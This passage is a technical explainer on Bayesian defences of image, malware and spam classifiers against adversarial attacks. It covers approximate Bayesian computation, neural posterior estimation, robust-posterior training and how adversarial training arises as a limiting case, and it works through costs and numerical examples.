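where $c_{\text{draw}}$ is the cost of drawing one clean input from $p(x)$ and $c_{\text{attack}}$ is the cost of solving the attacker's problem once. Classifying the $N$ accepted inputs adds little. The table assumes that the defender wants 20 draws and that a simulation takes one millisecond.

| Coordinates | Acceptance rate | Simulations for 20 draws | Time per query |
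|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 57 | 0.06 seconds |
| 76 | 0.0003 | 60,000 | 1 minute |
| 784 | $1.3 \times 10^{-36}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{37}$ | $5 \times 10^{26}$ years |

One millisecond may be too little time to simulate the attacker. In the malware test, the attacker chose among up to 77 versions of a program. For each version, he averaged the classifier's predictions for 40 similar programs to estimate how likely it was to pass. Simulating him directly takes up to 77 × 40 = 3,080 calls to the classifier, although the defender can store and reuse results. An attacker who alters images has far too many options to compare them all, so the defender has to simulate him with a gradient attack. With 50-step PGD, each simulation takes 50 backward passes through the network, and the sampler then discards almost all of the results.

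The toy case is unrealistic in two ways. Its 90% chance of a match at every pixel is too high, because a random clean digit usually shows a different numeral from the one in $x'$. But neighbouring pixels tend to match or differ together, which makes a complete match more likely than the formula implies. The table therefore illustrates how quickly the acceptance rate can fall, but doesn't predict the rate for MNIST.

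### What a tolerance achieves

Accepting near matches, as approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) does, raises the acceptance rate but introduces an error. Barber, Voss and Webster (2013), in *The Rate of Convergence for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, worked out how the two balance for the basic rejection method. If the sampler compares $q$ numbers, it keeps a simulation that lands within a $q$-dimensional ball of radius $\delta$ around the observed values. The volume of this ball is proportional to $\delta^q$, so the cost of one accepted draw grows in proportion to $\delta^{-q}$ as the tolerance shrinks. The bias shrinks only in proportion to $\delta^2$. With the best choice of $\delta$,

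$$\text{error} \propto \text{cost}^{-2/(q+4)}, \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \text{error} \propto \text{cost}^{-1/2}$$

for an average over exact draws.

Halving the error takes four times the computation with exact draws, regardless of the number of dimensions. With ABC, it takes $2^{(q+4)/2}$ times the computation, where $q$ is how many numbers the sampler compares. This factor is 5.7 for one number, 256 for 12, and about $4 \times 10^{118}$ for 784.

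These factors describe how fast the error falls on a given problem once the defender has used a great deal of computation. They don't show how large the error is, and Barber and colleagues warn against using the result to compare problems with different $q$. They also cite a suggestion that ABC can work in practice with more dimensions than such results imply. Still, a defender who starts with a poor approximation for an image has almost no chance of improving it with more computing power.

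### Describing clean pictures and attacks

Even a sampler with a high acceptance rate needs a generative model that proposes clean pictures. One option is a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Such a model is enough because ABC requires only the pictures, not their probabilities. The model must cover all the ways people write digits, because the sampler cannot return an original that the model never produces. Training the model may take a lot of computation, but the defender does it only once, before any query arrives.

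The defender could avoid rejections altogether by weighting each candidate $x$ in proportion to the attack channel $p(x' \mid x)$, the probability that an attack turns $x$ into $x'$. But for many attacks, there is no formula for this probability. With PGD from a random starting point, for example, she can run the attack on $x$ as often as she likes. To calculate the probability of one particular result, however, she would have to find every starting point that leads to it after 50 steps, each with a new gradient and possibly a projection. Arce and colleagues regard this as a more fundamental problem than memory.

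The problem does not arise for every attack. Suppose the attacker follows a fixed procedure that turns $x$ into $g(x, \theta)$ and then adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel. Arce and colleagues use a one-step attack of this kind as one of their channels. Its density is

$$p(x' \mid x, \theta) = \mathcal{N}\big(x';\, g(x, \theta),\, \sigma^2 I\big),$$

which the defender can evaluate by running the attack once and measuring how far the result is from $x'$. The noise makes the calculation possible, but it also commits her to an attacker who behaves in this way.

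### Using the training pictures as candidates

If the defender can evaluate the channel, she can also do without a generative model by using the training pictures as candidates for the original. Arce and colleagues derive two estimators of this kind. They start from the full Bayesian prediction,

$$p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D}) = \iiint p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(x, \theta, \phi \mid x', \mathcal{D})\; dx\, d\theta\, d\phi,$$

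where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\phi$ for the parameters of the model of clean pictures. The integral covers everything the defender doesn't know: the original picture and both sets of parameters. Even the small network in their digit experiments has more than 12,000 weights, in addition to the 784 pixels of the original.

Their first simplification is to assume that a single new input reveals almost nothing about the parameters, so that $p(\theta, \phi \mid x', \mathcal{D}) \approx p(\theta, \phi \mid \mathcal{D})$. The defender can then keep the posterior that she obtained in training. Applying Bayes' rule to the original picture gives

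$$p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\theta, \phi \mid \mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \mid \phi}\big[p(x' \mid x, \theta)\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x \mid \phi}\big[p(x' \mid x, \theta)\big]}\right].$$

Next, they replace the average over all clean pictures with an average over the $N$ training pictures $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and the average over the posterior with one over $S$ sampled settings of the weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$. The result is the offline estimator:

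$$w_{si} = \frac{p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s)}{\sum_{k} p(x' \mid x_k, \theta_s)}, \qquad p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}\Big[\sum_{i} w_{si}\; p(y \mid x_i, \theta_s)\Big].$$

The name refers to the posterior, which stays fixed after training, but the defender has to recompute the weights for every input. A training image gets a large weight if an attack on it would probably have produced $x'$.

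The online estimator drops the assumption that $x'$ reveals nothing about the parameters. It adds up all $S \times N$ combinations before dividing:

$$p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D}) \approx \frac{\sum_{s}\sum_{i} p(y \mid x_i, \theta_s)\; p(x' \mid x_i, \theta_s)}{\sum_{s}\sum_{k} p(x' \mid x_k, \theta_s)}.$$

The online estimator counts a setting of the weights more heavily if it makes the observed input more probable. Suppose there are two settings and two training pictures, a clear 2 and a clear 7. Under the first setting, the channel gives $x'$ a density of 0.08 if the original was the 2 and 0.02 if it was the 7, so a 2 has a probability of 80%. Under the second setting, the densities are 0.001 and 0.009, so a 2 has a probability of 10%. The offline estimator counts both settings equally, which gives a 2 a probability of 45%, so it labels the input a 7. The online estimator counts the first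 setting ten times as heavily, because its densities add up to 0.10 instead of 0.01. This gives a 2 a probability of 74%, so it labels the input a 2.

Both need $S \times N$ channel evaluations per query. With five settings and all 60,000 MNIST training digits, classifying one digit takes 300,000 simulated attacks. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has about 1.28 million training pictures, so the number rises to 6.4 million. If each attack takes 50 gradient steps, one query requires 320 million backward passes. The training pictures alone take up about 193 gigabytes at 224 by 224 pixels and one byte per colour value.

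Arce and colleagues measured the time per query on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. An ordinary Bayesian neural network classified a digit in 1.60 milliseconds, while the online estimator took 2,470 milliseconds, about 1,500 times as long. For three regression datasets with low-dimensional inputs, the estimator took about 3.4 milliseconds instead of 0.6. To save memory, they used only 100 randomly chosen training pictures and five settings of the weights. If the time is proportional to the number of pictures, using the full MNIST training set would take about 25 minutes per digit.

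Much of this time may be avoidable. For the channel with Gaussian noise, neither the attacked version $g(x_i, \theta_s)$ of a training picture nor the prediction $p(y \mid x_i, \theta_s)$ depends on $x'$, so the defender could compute them all in advance. A query would then require only the distances between $x'$ and the stored pictures. With five settings, the attacked MNIST pictures would take up less than a gigabyte at four bytes per pixel. The attacked ImageNet pictures would take up about 960 gigabytes at one byte per value, which is a lot of memory but feasible.

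A more serious problem is that none of the training pictures is the original. Someone's new handwritten 2 differs in many pixels from every 2 in the collection, so the estimator has to rely on pictures that are merely similar. Under the Gaussian channel, the weight of a training picture is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x' - g(x_i, \theta_s)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

Suppose the two nearest attacked training pictures are at distances 6 and 7 from $x'$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the nearer one gets about $2 \times 10^{31}$ times as much weight, so the average over the whole training set reduces to a single picture. To bring the ratio down to 5, the defender would have to set $\sigma$ to 2, twice the range from black to white, but then pictures of other digits also get substantial weight. Arce and colleagues report that both estimators smooth the predictions too much and lose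 accuracy on clean digits. Faster hardware cannot correct this, and more training pictures help only slowly because close matches are rare in hundreds of dimensions.

### Comparing fewer numbers

A defender who returns to ABC can try to reduce the number of dimensions in the comparison. *Modelling extremes using approximate Bayesian Computation* (2014) points out that measuring the difference between two pictures by a single distance hides the number of dimensions without reducing it, since the distance is small only if all the pixels are close.

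Summary statistics reduce the number of features to compare. In the malware test, AB-ACRA compared 12 instead of 76. According to *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015), the choice of statistics has to balance two errors. Using too many makes matches rare, so the tolerance has to grow, and using too few loses details of the data.

This balance is hard to strike when the unknown is itself an image. *Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) proves that, for the results to be statistically reasonable, the acceptance rate must fall faster when there are more unknowns. *Asymptotics of approximate Bayesian computation when summary statistics converge at heterogeneous rates* (2023) requires at least as many informative statistics as unknowns. For an MNIST digit, that would be at least 784 statistics, no fewer than the pixels the defender started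 with. Both results concern datasets that keep growing, but the defender has a single attacked image, so they are only a guide here.

A recent result on random summaries gives a similar count. *Compressed Simulation-Based Inference* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) compresses large datasets into random low-dimensional sketches and shows that $2p + 1$ sketches are enough for its estimate of $p$ unknowns to converge on the correct posterior. For a model with five unknowns, 11 sketches can therefore replace millions of observations. For an unknown picture of 784 pixels, the formula gives 1,569, about twice as many numbers as $x'$ contains.

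The defender needs only the label, but comparing only the ten probabilities that the classifier assigns to the digits would discard the visual evidence that the attack left intact. In this shorter comparison, she would look for clean digits whose attacked versions produce the same probabilities as $x'$, but the attacker chose $x'$ to manipulate those probabilities. If his attack makes both 2s and 3s come out as confident 7s, the sampler accepts both, which leaves the original digit undetermined even if a person could recognize it at once from the image.

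### Narrowing the search in stages

Plain rejection sampling uses most of its simulations on candidates that had very little chance of acceptance, as *A rare event approach to high dimensional Approximate Bayesian computation* (2016) points out. Sequential methods reduce this waste by starting with a loose tolerance, keeping the candidates that pass, changing each slightly, and repeating the test with a tighter tolerance.

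Sampling in stages could greatly reduce the computation. If half of the candidates pass at every stage, the sampler can reach an event with a probability of $10^{-36}$ in about 120 stages, because $2^{120}$ is about $10^{36}$. With 1,000 candidates per stage, it would simulate 120,000 attacks, which would take two minutes at one millisecond each.

This calculation assumes that the sampler can easily find new candidates at every stage. A changed candidate must still look like a clean digit, and an attack on it must still land within the tolerance of $x'$. With 784 pixels, most sizeable random changes violate one of these conditions. The sampler therefore has to make many very small changes, which raises the number of simulations well above 120,000. The stages must also run in sequence, so adding processors cannot remove the delay. Gallego and colleagues used the basic version of ABC and left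 more sophisticated versions to future research.

Importance sampling draws candidates from a distribution that favours plausible originals, then weights them to correct for that bias. *Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation* cites a version by Li and Fearnhead in which the acceptance rate need not fall to zero as the tolerance shrinks. But for images, the defender would need a distribution concentrated on realistic pictures that an attack could have turned into $x'$, which is very nearly the origin distribution she is trying to find.

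### Training a network to find the originals

All the samplers above start from scratch with each query. Neural posterior estimation does the work once, in advance. The defender takes clean training pictures, simulates an attack on each, and trains a second network to predict the clean picture from the attacked one. This network does not return a single best guess. It is a conditional generative model $q_\psi(x \mid x')$ with parameters $\psi$, from which she can draw many different originals for the same $x'$. Training minimises

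$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x),\; x' \sim p(x' \mid x)}\big[-\log q_\psi(x \mid x')\big],$$

and if the network is flexible enough and has enough data, the minimum lies where $q_\psi(x \mid x')$ equals the origin distribution.

This avoids several of the earlier difficulties. Training uses every simulated attack, so there is no acceptance rate. The defender has to run the attack but doesn't have to calculate its probability. She also needs no separate generative model, because the second network learns from the training pictures what clean pictures look like. Statisticians call the general approach simulation-based inference, and the guide *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) recommends it for applications that require fast answers to many queries. In the standard form, each new observation requires only one forward pass through the network, according to *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural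 Posterior Estimation* (2026).

Most experience with these methods comes from much smaller problems. The usual benchmarks have fewer than 30 unknowns, according to *High-Dimensional Simulation-Based Inference in Latent Spaces* (Kühmichel, Radev and colleagues, 2026), which tested the approach on unknowns the size of images. In one test, the network had to recover 32 by 32 pixel pictures of clothing from blurred and noisy copies. In another, it had to use a map to produce a colour satellite image of the same place, with 256 by 256 pixels and therefore 196,608 unknown values.

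One study compared networks that generate the pixels directly with networks that generate a short code, which a decoder turns into a picture. The code is useful because pictures vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. In a test with a known answer, the network had to infer 2,080 numbers that depended on only eight underlying quantities, and a code of eight numbers was enough. With shorter codes, the quality of the results quickly declined.

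For the clothing pictures, both kinds of network produced fairly accurate uncertainty estimates. Their 90% intervals contained the true pixel value 83% to 89% of the time. Using a code made sampling 50 to 62 times faster, but the pictures lost fine detail. A classifier trained to tell the generated pictures from real ones was right 76% to 80% of the time for the networks with a code and 52% of the time for those without, where 50% is chance.

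The satellite images were harder. The 90% intervals contained the true value only 45% of the time without a code and 82% with one. The classifier recognised the generated images with 93% accuracy without a code and 98% with one. Kühmichel and colleagues ran this test only once and gave both versions the same training time, so longer training might change the comparison.

These results are strong evidence that the originals of an image can be sampled, but they do not yet show that a classifier could rely on the samples. None of the tests involved an attack. An attacker adapts the changes to the picture and the classifier, whereas a camera's blur is the same for every picture. The missing detail could also matter, because the defender passes the generated pictures to a network trained on sharp ones.

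The defender also can't change her assumptions about the attacker between queries without simulating new attacks and retraining the inference network, because those assumptions are built into it. If the attack depends on the classifier's weights, she may have to do the same whenever she updates the classifier. If an attack is unlike the simulated ones, the network can infer wrong originals with high confidence. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) lists this mismatch between simulation and reality among the open problems for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Arruda, Bracher and colleagues review the same models in *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) and expect them to give fast and accurate estimates from both simulated and real data.

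In a variant called neural likelihood estimation, the network learns the attack channel $p(x' \mid x)$ instead of the origin distribution. This provides the missing formula for iterative attacks, but the defender still has to search for likely originals at every query. Sequential neural methods concentrate the simulations on one $x'$, which improves accuracy for that input but requires new training for the next one. Arce and colleagues call sequential neural posterior estimation promising but did not test it.

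Of these options, the network that learns the origin distribution in advance comes closest to making the average tractable for images, because it moves most of the computation into training. The defender runs attacks on her training images before deployment, but for each query she still has to generate several possible originals and classify them all.

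## How does training on simulated attacks avoid the intractable step?

The defender can avoid generating originals for every query by training the classifier itself on attacked pictures.

### Why the attack is easier to run forwards

Suppose the defender takes an image of a 2 from the training set. She knows the clean picture $x$, its label $y$ and the classifier's weights $\theta$, which are all the attack formulas require. She can turn $x$ into an attacked copy $x'$ with one gradient step, or with fifty for a stronger attack. If she varies the attack at random, each run gives her one draw from $p(x' \mid x)$, and she can train on every draw.

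Once the classifier is in service, she has $x'$ and needs $x$. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid x') = \frac{p(x' \mid x)\,p(x)}{\int p(x' \mid \tilde{x})\,p(\tilde{x})\,d\tilde{x}}.$$

Inferring the original picture from an observed one requires the attack channel, the distribution of clean pictures $p(x)$, and an integral over every picture $\tilde{x}$ that could have been the original. In the three-word spam example, predicting what a spammer would do to one message took one comparison of two words, but finding the origins of one observed message took 1,000 simulated messages.

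Training starts from clean pictures, so it only runs the attack forwards. This does not explain why a model trained on forward simulations should give good answers about an $x'$ of unknown origin. Two papers offer different explanations, and the earlier one has a gap.

### An objective with four terms

*Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* proposes a training scheme for problems too large for AB-ACRA, the sampler that works in operation. For each training picture and its attacked copy, the objective combines four terms:

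$$\underbrace{\log p(y \mid x, \theta), \quad \log p(y \mid x', \theta)}_{\text{probability of the correct label}} \qquad \underbrace{\log p(x \mid \theta), \quad \log p(x' \mid \theta)}_{\text{density of the picture}}$$

Training raises the two label terms, so that the model reads both pictures correctly, and brings the two density terms closer together.

The density terms may seem out of place, since a discriminative classifier has no description of what pictures look like. However, its outputs can define one. A neural classifier computes a score $f_\theta(x)[y]$ for each label, then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get probabilities. If one divides by a total over all possible pictures as well as all labels, the same scores give a joint distribution:

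$$p(x, y \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp f_\theta(x)[y]}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \int \sum_{k} \exp f_\theta(x)[k]\; dx$$

Summing over the labels gives the density of a picture, which researchers usually express through its energy $E_\theta(x)$:

$$p(x \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp(-E_\theta(x))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad E_\theta(x) = -\log \sum_{k} \exp f_\theta(x)[k]$$

A picture with low energy has a high density. Nobody can compute the density itself, because the normalising constant $Z(\theta)$ covers every possible picture. But $Z(\theta)$ is the same for all pictures, so it cancels when the objective compares two of them:

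$$\log p(x \mid \theta) - \log p(x' \mid \theta) = E_\theta(x') - E_\theta(x)$$

For example, suppose a classifier with three labels gives a clean picture the scores 5, 1 and 0, and its attacked copy the scores 2, 3 and 0. Their energies are −5.02 and −3.35, a gap of 1.67, so the model assigns the clean picture about 5.3 times the density of the attacked one. Computing this takes one forward pass per picture.

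### Attacks with random noise

To produce the attacked copies, Gallego and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that adds random noise to every gradient step. Without noise, repeated gradient steps climb to a peak and stay there. With noise of the right size, they keep moving and visit each region about as often as its probability warrants. For a target density $\pi$, the rule is

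$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \epsilon\,\nabla \log \pi(z_t) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, 2\epsilon I).$$

After many small steps, the points $z_t$ are approximately draws from $\pi$. "Stochastic gradient" means that the software may estimate the gradient from a small random batch of data.

The attack applies this idea to the pixels:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p(y \mid x_t, \theta)\big) + \mathcal{N}(0,\, 2\epsilon I)$$

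The signed step lowers the probability of the correct label, as in PGD, and the noise makes each run end at a different point. The results don't exactly follow a target distribution, because the attack keeps only the sign of the gradient and stops after a limited number of steps. They are better understood as outputs of a noisy attack, whose spread represents the defender's uncertainty.

Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and the attack takes 20 steps on an MNIST digit with pixel values from 0 to 1. The signed steps shift each pixel by at most 0.02, while the noise typically shifts it by 0.2. The signed steps can still do more damage because the random shifts mostly cancel. In an additive model whose weights all have size $m$, the signed steps move the score by up to $15.7m$, while the noise moves it by about $5.6m$.

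The defender doesn't know how strong the attack will be either, so the scheme also draws the step size and the number of steps at random. Natural choices are a beta distribution, rescaled to a reasonable range, for the step size and a Poisson distribution, which gives whole numbers, for the number of steps.

The attacker has his own uncertainty, since he may not know the classifier's weights. The scheme represents this by keeping several copies of the weights, $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_K$, and computing attacks against them. It moves each copy by Langevin steps too, so that the copies approximate draws from the posterior. One round of training has three steps:

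1. Take a batch of clean pictures and their labels.
2. Draw a step size and a number of steps, and run the noisy attack against the sampled weights to get the attacked copies.
3. Update each copy of the weights by a gradient step on the objective, using clean and attacked pictures in equal numbers, and add noise.

After training, the classifier answers each query by averaging the predictions of the $K$ copies. This requires $K$ forward passes, but no attack and no search for originals.

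### What the digit experiment measured

In the group's MNIST tests, a two-layer network classified 99% of clean digits correctly, but one-step attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The group compared ordinary training, adversarial training and its own scheme under one-step and PGD attacks of increasing strength. It reported that adding uncertainty about the attacker tends to make a model more robust than adversarial training alone.

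The preprint also gives the energy gap between clean and attacked digits. The last column converts each gap into a ratio of densities.

| Training | Energy gap | Ratio of densities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.204 | 9.1 |
| Adversarial training | 1.763 | 5.8 |
| Large-scale ARA training | 0.070 | 1.07 |

Adversarial training hardly narrows the gap, while the new scheme almost closes it. This is unsurprising, because only the new scheme's training objective includes the gap. These results are evidence that the optimisation worked, but not that a small gap protects the classifier.

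These gaps date from 2020. The 2024 journal version by Gallego and colleagues keeps the same division of work. Its initial procedure, approximate Bayesian computation, runs in operation, and its scalable alternative for large problems runs during training.

### Does a small energy gap justify the shortcut?

The preprint's reason for closing the gap comes from Bayes' rule in its short form:

$$p(x \mid x') = p(x' \mid x)\,\frac{p(x)}{p(x')}$$

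If $p(x)$ is close to $p(x')$, the fraction $p(x)/p(x')$ is close to 1, and the attack channel $p(x' \mid x)$ can apparently be used in place of the origin distribution $p(x \mid x')$. Training could then simulate attacks forward instead of computing the intractable inverse.

The argument fails because it uses $p(x')$ in two senses. In Bayes' rule, $p(x')$ is the probability of receiving $x'$ when attackers are at work, which is the integral in the longer version of the formula. In the training objective, it is the density the model assigns to $x'$ as an image, computed by the same function as the density of $x$.

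Suppose there are only three possible pictures, A, B and C, all equally common among clean inputs. An attacker turns A and B into C and leaves C alone, so the classifier always receives C, and each picture is the original a third of the time. The clean densities are equal, so the condition for the shortcut holds exactly. But the forward probabilities of getting C from A, B and C are all 1, so the shortcut gives each picture a probability of 1 of being the original. That is impossible, because only one of them can be the original. The shortcut used the clean probability of C, which is a third, where Bayes' rule requires the probability of receiving C, which is 1.

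If all candidate originals are equally common, the defender can correct the result by dividing the three forward probabilities by their total, whatever the density of $x'$. But to compute the total she has to go through all the candidates, which is the step she wanted to avoid. She also can't find originals by running the attack on $x'$, because that pushes the picture further from the correct label. The forward and backward probabilities agree only if the change has no preferred direction, as with symmetric noise, and the clean pictures nearby are equally common.

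Another weakness is that the energy can change without changing the predictions. If the network adds the same number to all of a picture's scores, the label probabilities stay the same because the added number cancels in the division. In the example with three labels, adding 1.67 to each score of the attacked picture closes the gap, but the classifier still chooses the wrong label. Any protection from this scheme must therefore come largely from training on the correct labels of attacked pictures, as in adversarial training, although the density terms may influence the weights the network learns.

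Measurements on photographs give another reason not to treat the model's density as the frequency of attacked inputs. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers Under the Lens of Energy-Based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) reports PGD attacks on networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When the attack aimed at any wrong label, the attacked pictures had lower energy than the originals, and so higher density under the model. These networks had not trained on attacked pictures, so they could not have learned how often such pictures arrive. Attacks aimed at a particular wrong label raised the energy instead. Because the energy difference can be positive or negative, an average near zero is informative only if the positive and negative differences don't cancel.

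The energy gap may still be useful as a warning sign during training. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2025) tracks it through two known failures. In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on one-step attacks suddenly loses its resistance to stronger ones. In robust overfitting, its robustness on new pictures declines while its results on the training pictures keep improving. The behaviour of the gap diverges markedly in both cases. This gives a practical reason to monitor the gap, and perhaps to penalise it, that doesn't depend on the argument from Bayes' rule. Penalising it might not prevent these failures, though, since the gap could be a symptom rather than a cause.

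### An unseen attacked copy of every training picture

Arce and colleagues use only forward simulation and need no such substitution, because they change what they assume the training labels depend on. In their model for protection in operation, the label depends on the clean picture. In their model for protection in training, each clean picture $x_i$ has an unobserved attacked copy $x_i'$, and the label $y_i$ depends on that copy instead.

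Training pretends that whoever labelled the digit saw the attacked picture, although they saw the clean one. The purpose is to make the training data informative about attacked inputs. The weights now fit the data well only if they make the recorded label probable for attacked copies of the picture.

The unseen copy $x_i'$ has to be averaged out to give the probability of the label. By the rules of probability,

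$$p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) = \int p(y_i,\, x_i' \mid x_i, \theta)\, dx_i' = \int p(y_i \mid x_i', x_i, \theta)\; p(x_i' \mid x_i, \theta)\, dx_i'.$$

Once the attacked copy is known, the clean picture adds nothing about the label in this model, so $x_i$ drops out of the first factor:

$$p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta) = \int p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)\; p(x_i' \mid x_i, \theta)\, dx_i'$$

The paper prints $x_i$ instead of $x_i'$ in the first factor of this last integral, which must be a misprint. With $x_i$, the factor would not depend on the attack and would move outside the integral. The channel would then integrate to 1, and the attack would drop out of the model. The paper's independence assumptions and its next equation both agree with $x_i'$.

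Suppose the channel produces three equally likely copies of a 2, and the model gives them a 90%, a 60% and a 30% chance of being a 2. The probability of the label is their average, 60%. For a real channel, the defender can estimate the average by running the attack a few times. She never has to calculate how likely the attack is to produce a particular picture, so she can train on PGD even though there is no formula for that probability. In operation, she would need the formula to weight the candidates.

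The posterior over all the unknowns then splits into two parts. As before, $\phi$ stands for the parameters of a model of clean pictures:

$$p(\theta, \phi \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; \Big[\, p(\theta) \prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \mid x_i, \theta}\; p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta) \Big] \cdot \Big[\, p(\phi) \prod_i p(x_i \mid \phi) \Big]$$

If the defender's prior beliefs about $\theta$ and $\phi$ are independent, the left bracket contains only $\theta$ and the right bracket only $\phi$. She can then learn $\theta$ from the left bracket and ignore the right one, so she needs no generative model of digits or photographs. In operation she can't do without one, because she doesn't know the clean picture and has to weigh the possible ones by how common they are.

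Arce and colleagues call the distribution of $\theta$ from the left bracket the robust posterior. When $x'$ arrives, the classifier averages its predictions over this posterior as usual. This assumes that one new picture provides almost no information about the weights. The model then treats $x'$ like the attacked copies it saw in training. This is a coherent reason for using forward simulation, but the defence in operation uses a different model, and the two models can give different predictions.

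### Fitting the robust posterior

Even the robust posterior has no formula that the software could sample from directly, so Arce and colleagues approximate it by variational inference, which turns the problem into an optimisation. The modeller chooses a simple family of distributions $q_\psi(\theta)$ and adjusts the parameters $\psi$ until the distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. In their networks, each weight gets an independent normal distribution, so $\psi$ holds one mean and one spread per weight. The digit classifier has more than 12,000 weights, so there are more than 24,000 numbers to adjust.

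The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The software can't compute the divergence from an unknown posterior, but it can compute a related quantity, the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q_\psi}\Big[\sum_i \log \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \mid x_i, \theta}\; p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\psi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$

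This bound and the divergence from the posterior add up to a fixed number, the log-probability of the training labels. Raising the bound therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount. The first part of the bound is higher when the weights label attacked copies correctly, and the last part keeps the approximation close to the prior.

The logarithm of an average causes trouble in training. Its gradient is one average divided by another, and estimating both from a few simulated attacks gives a biased result. The remedy is Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms:

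$$\log \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \mid x_i, \theta}\; p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{x_i' \mid x_i, \theta}\, \log p(y_i \mid x_i', \theta)$$

Substituting the right-hand side into $\mathcal{L}(\psi)$ gives a lower bound on the original bound. All the averages are now on the outside, so one draw of the weights and one simulated attack are enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient. This requires writing each random draw as a fixed function of noise, for instance a weight as its mean plus its spread times a standard normal number.

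The replacement also changes what the model learns, as a comparison of two sets of three equally likely attacked copies shows:

| Probability of the correct label | Logarithm of the average | Average of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | −0.51 | −2.37 |

The exact likelihood is nearly the same in both rows. The lower bound is much worse in the bottom row, so training on it puts much more weight on stopping the one attack that succeeds. This may well help a defender, although it moves the fitted distribution further from the posterior that the model defines.

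Arce and colleagues also describe an estimator for the original bound. It runs several attacks on each picture and weights each attacked copy's gradient in proportion to the probability of the correct label for that copy. In the bottom row, the successful attack would get only 0.06% of the weight. This estimator is also biased, but the bias disappears as the number of draws grows.

The procedure works with any channel the defender can simulate in this way. Besides the one-step attack with Gaussian noise, the experiments use a mixture channel, which adds only noise to the picture with probability 0.4. Otherwise, it takes a gradient step of total size 1 on one of three losses, chosen with equal probability: the ordinary classification loss, a loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and one that makes the model as unsure as possible. In a third channel, a second network takes the picture and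 its label and outputs a mean change and a spread for every pixel. The two networks train in turn, the second to raise the classifier's loss and the classifier to lower it.

### Adversarial training as a limiting case

Ordinary adversarial training follows from this model after three simplifications, as Arce and colleagues prove. The defender replaces the distribution of attacks by the single worst one inside the allowed region around $x_i$, so the average over the channel becomes one term. The log-posterior is then, up to a constant,

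$$\log p(\theta) + \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i^*, \theta), \qquad x_i^* = \arg\max_{z \,\in\, x_i + \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, z, y_i),$$

where the loss $L$ is the negative log-probability of the correct label. Next, she keeps only the most probable setting of the weights instead of the whole posterior. If her prior also favours no setting over another, the term $\log p(\theta)$ drops out, and finding the best weights means solving

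$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{z \,\in\, x_i + \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, z, y_i).$$

This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, with a sum over the training data in place of the expectation. When each image has one fixed attack, Jensen's inequality becomes an equality, so the lower bound is exact.

The derivation has a weak point in its treatment of the label. In the formal model, the label is generated after the attack, so the channel $p(x' \mid x, \theta)$ doesn't depend on $y$. But the worst-case attack maximises the loss for the correct label, and most of the channels in the experiments also use that label. Suppose a model that classifies pictures only as 2s or 7s gives a picture a 70% chance of being a 2. An attack against the label 2 lowers this to 30%, and an attack against the label 7 lowers the chance of a 7 from 30% to 5%. The two lowered values add up to 35% instead of 100%,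 so they are not a proper likelihood.

This problem matters because Arce and colleagues criticise an earlier method, Ye and Zhu's Bayesian Adversarial Learning (2018), for a related inconsistency. That method alternates between drawing weights that make the loss small and drawing attacked data that make it large. The supplement to the 2025 paper proves that no single joint distribution has both steps as its conditional distributions. The later framework is consistent in theory, and remains so for channels that ignore the label, such as random noise or attacks that only make the model less certain. For attacks that use the label, it is safer to regard the training objective as a loss in Bayesian form, which can still produce a robust classifier.

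### What the defender has to assume

Both schemes train the model by following gradients, so its output must change smoothly with its weights. The attacks on images also need gradients with respect to the pixels. Neural networks and logistic regression meet these conditions, but a random forest does not, because its output changes in jumps. AB-ACRA does not have this restriction, because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

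Gallego's training scheme only partly applies to discrete inputs such as words. When his group used it on spam, they could not add small amounts of noise to words, which are either present or absent. The group kept only the uncertainty about the weights, with five sampled copies, and protected a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers. Both models recovered from the loss of accuracy caused by the attack.

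The simulated attacks must also leave the true label unchanged. If they change a 3 so much that people would read it as an 8, training teaches the model to call an 8 a 3. The defender therefore has to limit the strength of the simulated attacks, even if real attacks have no such limit.

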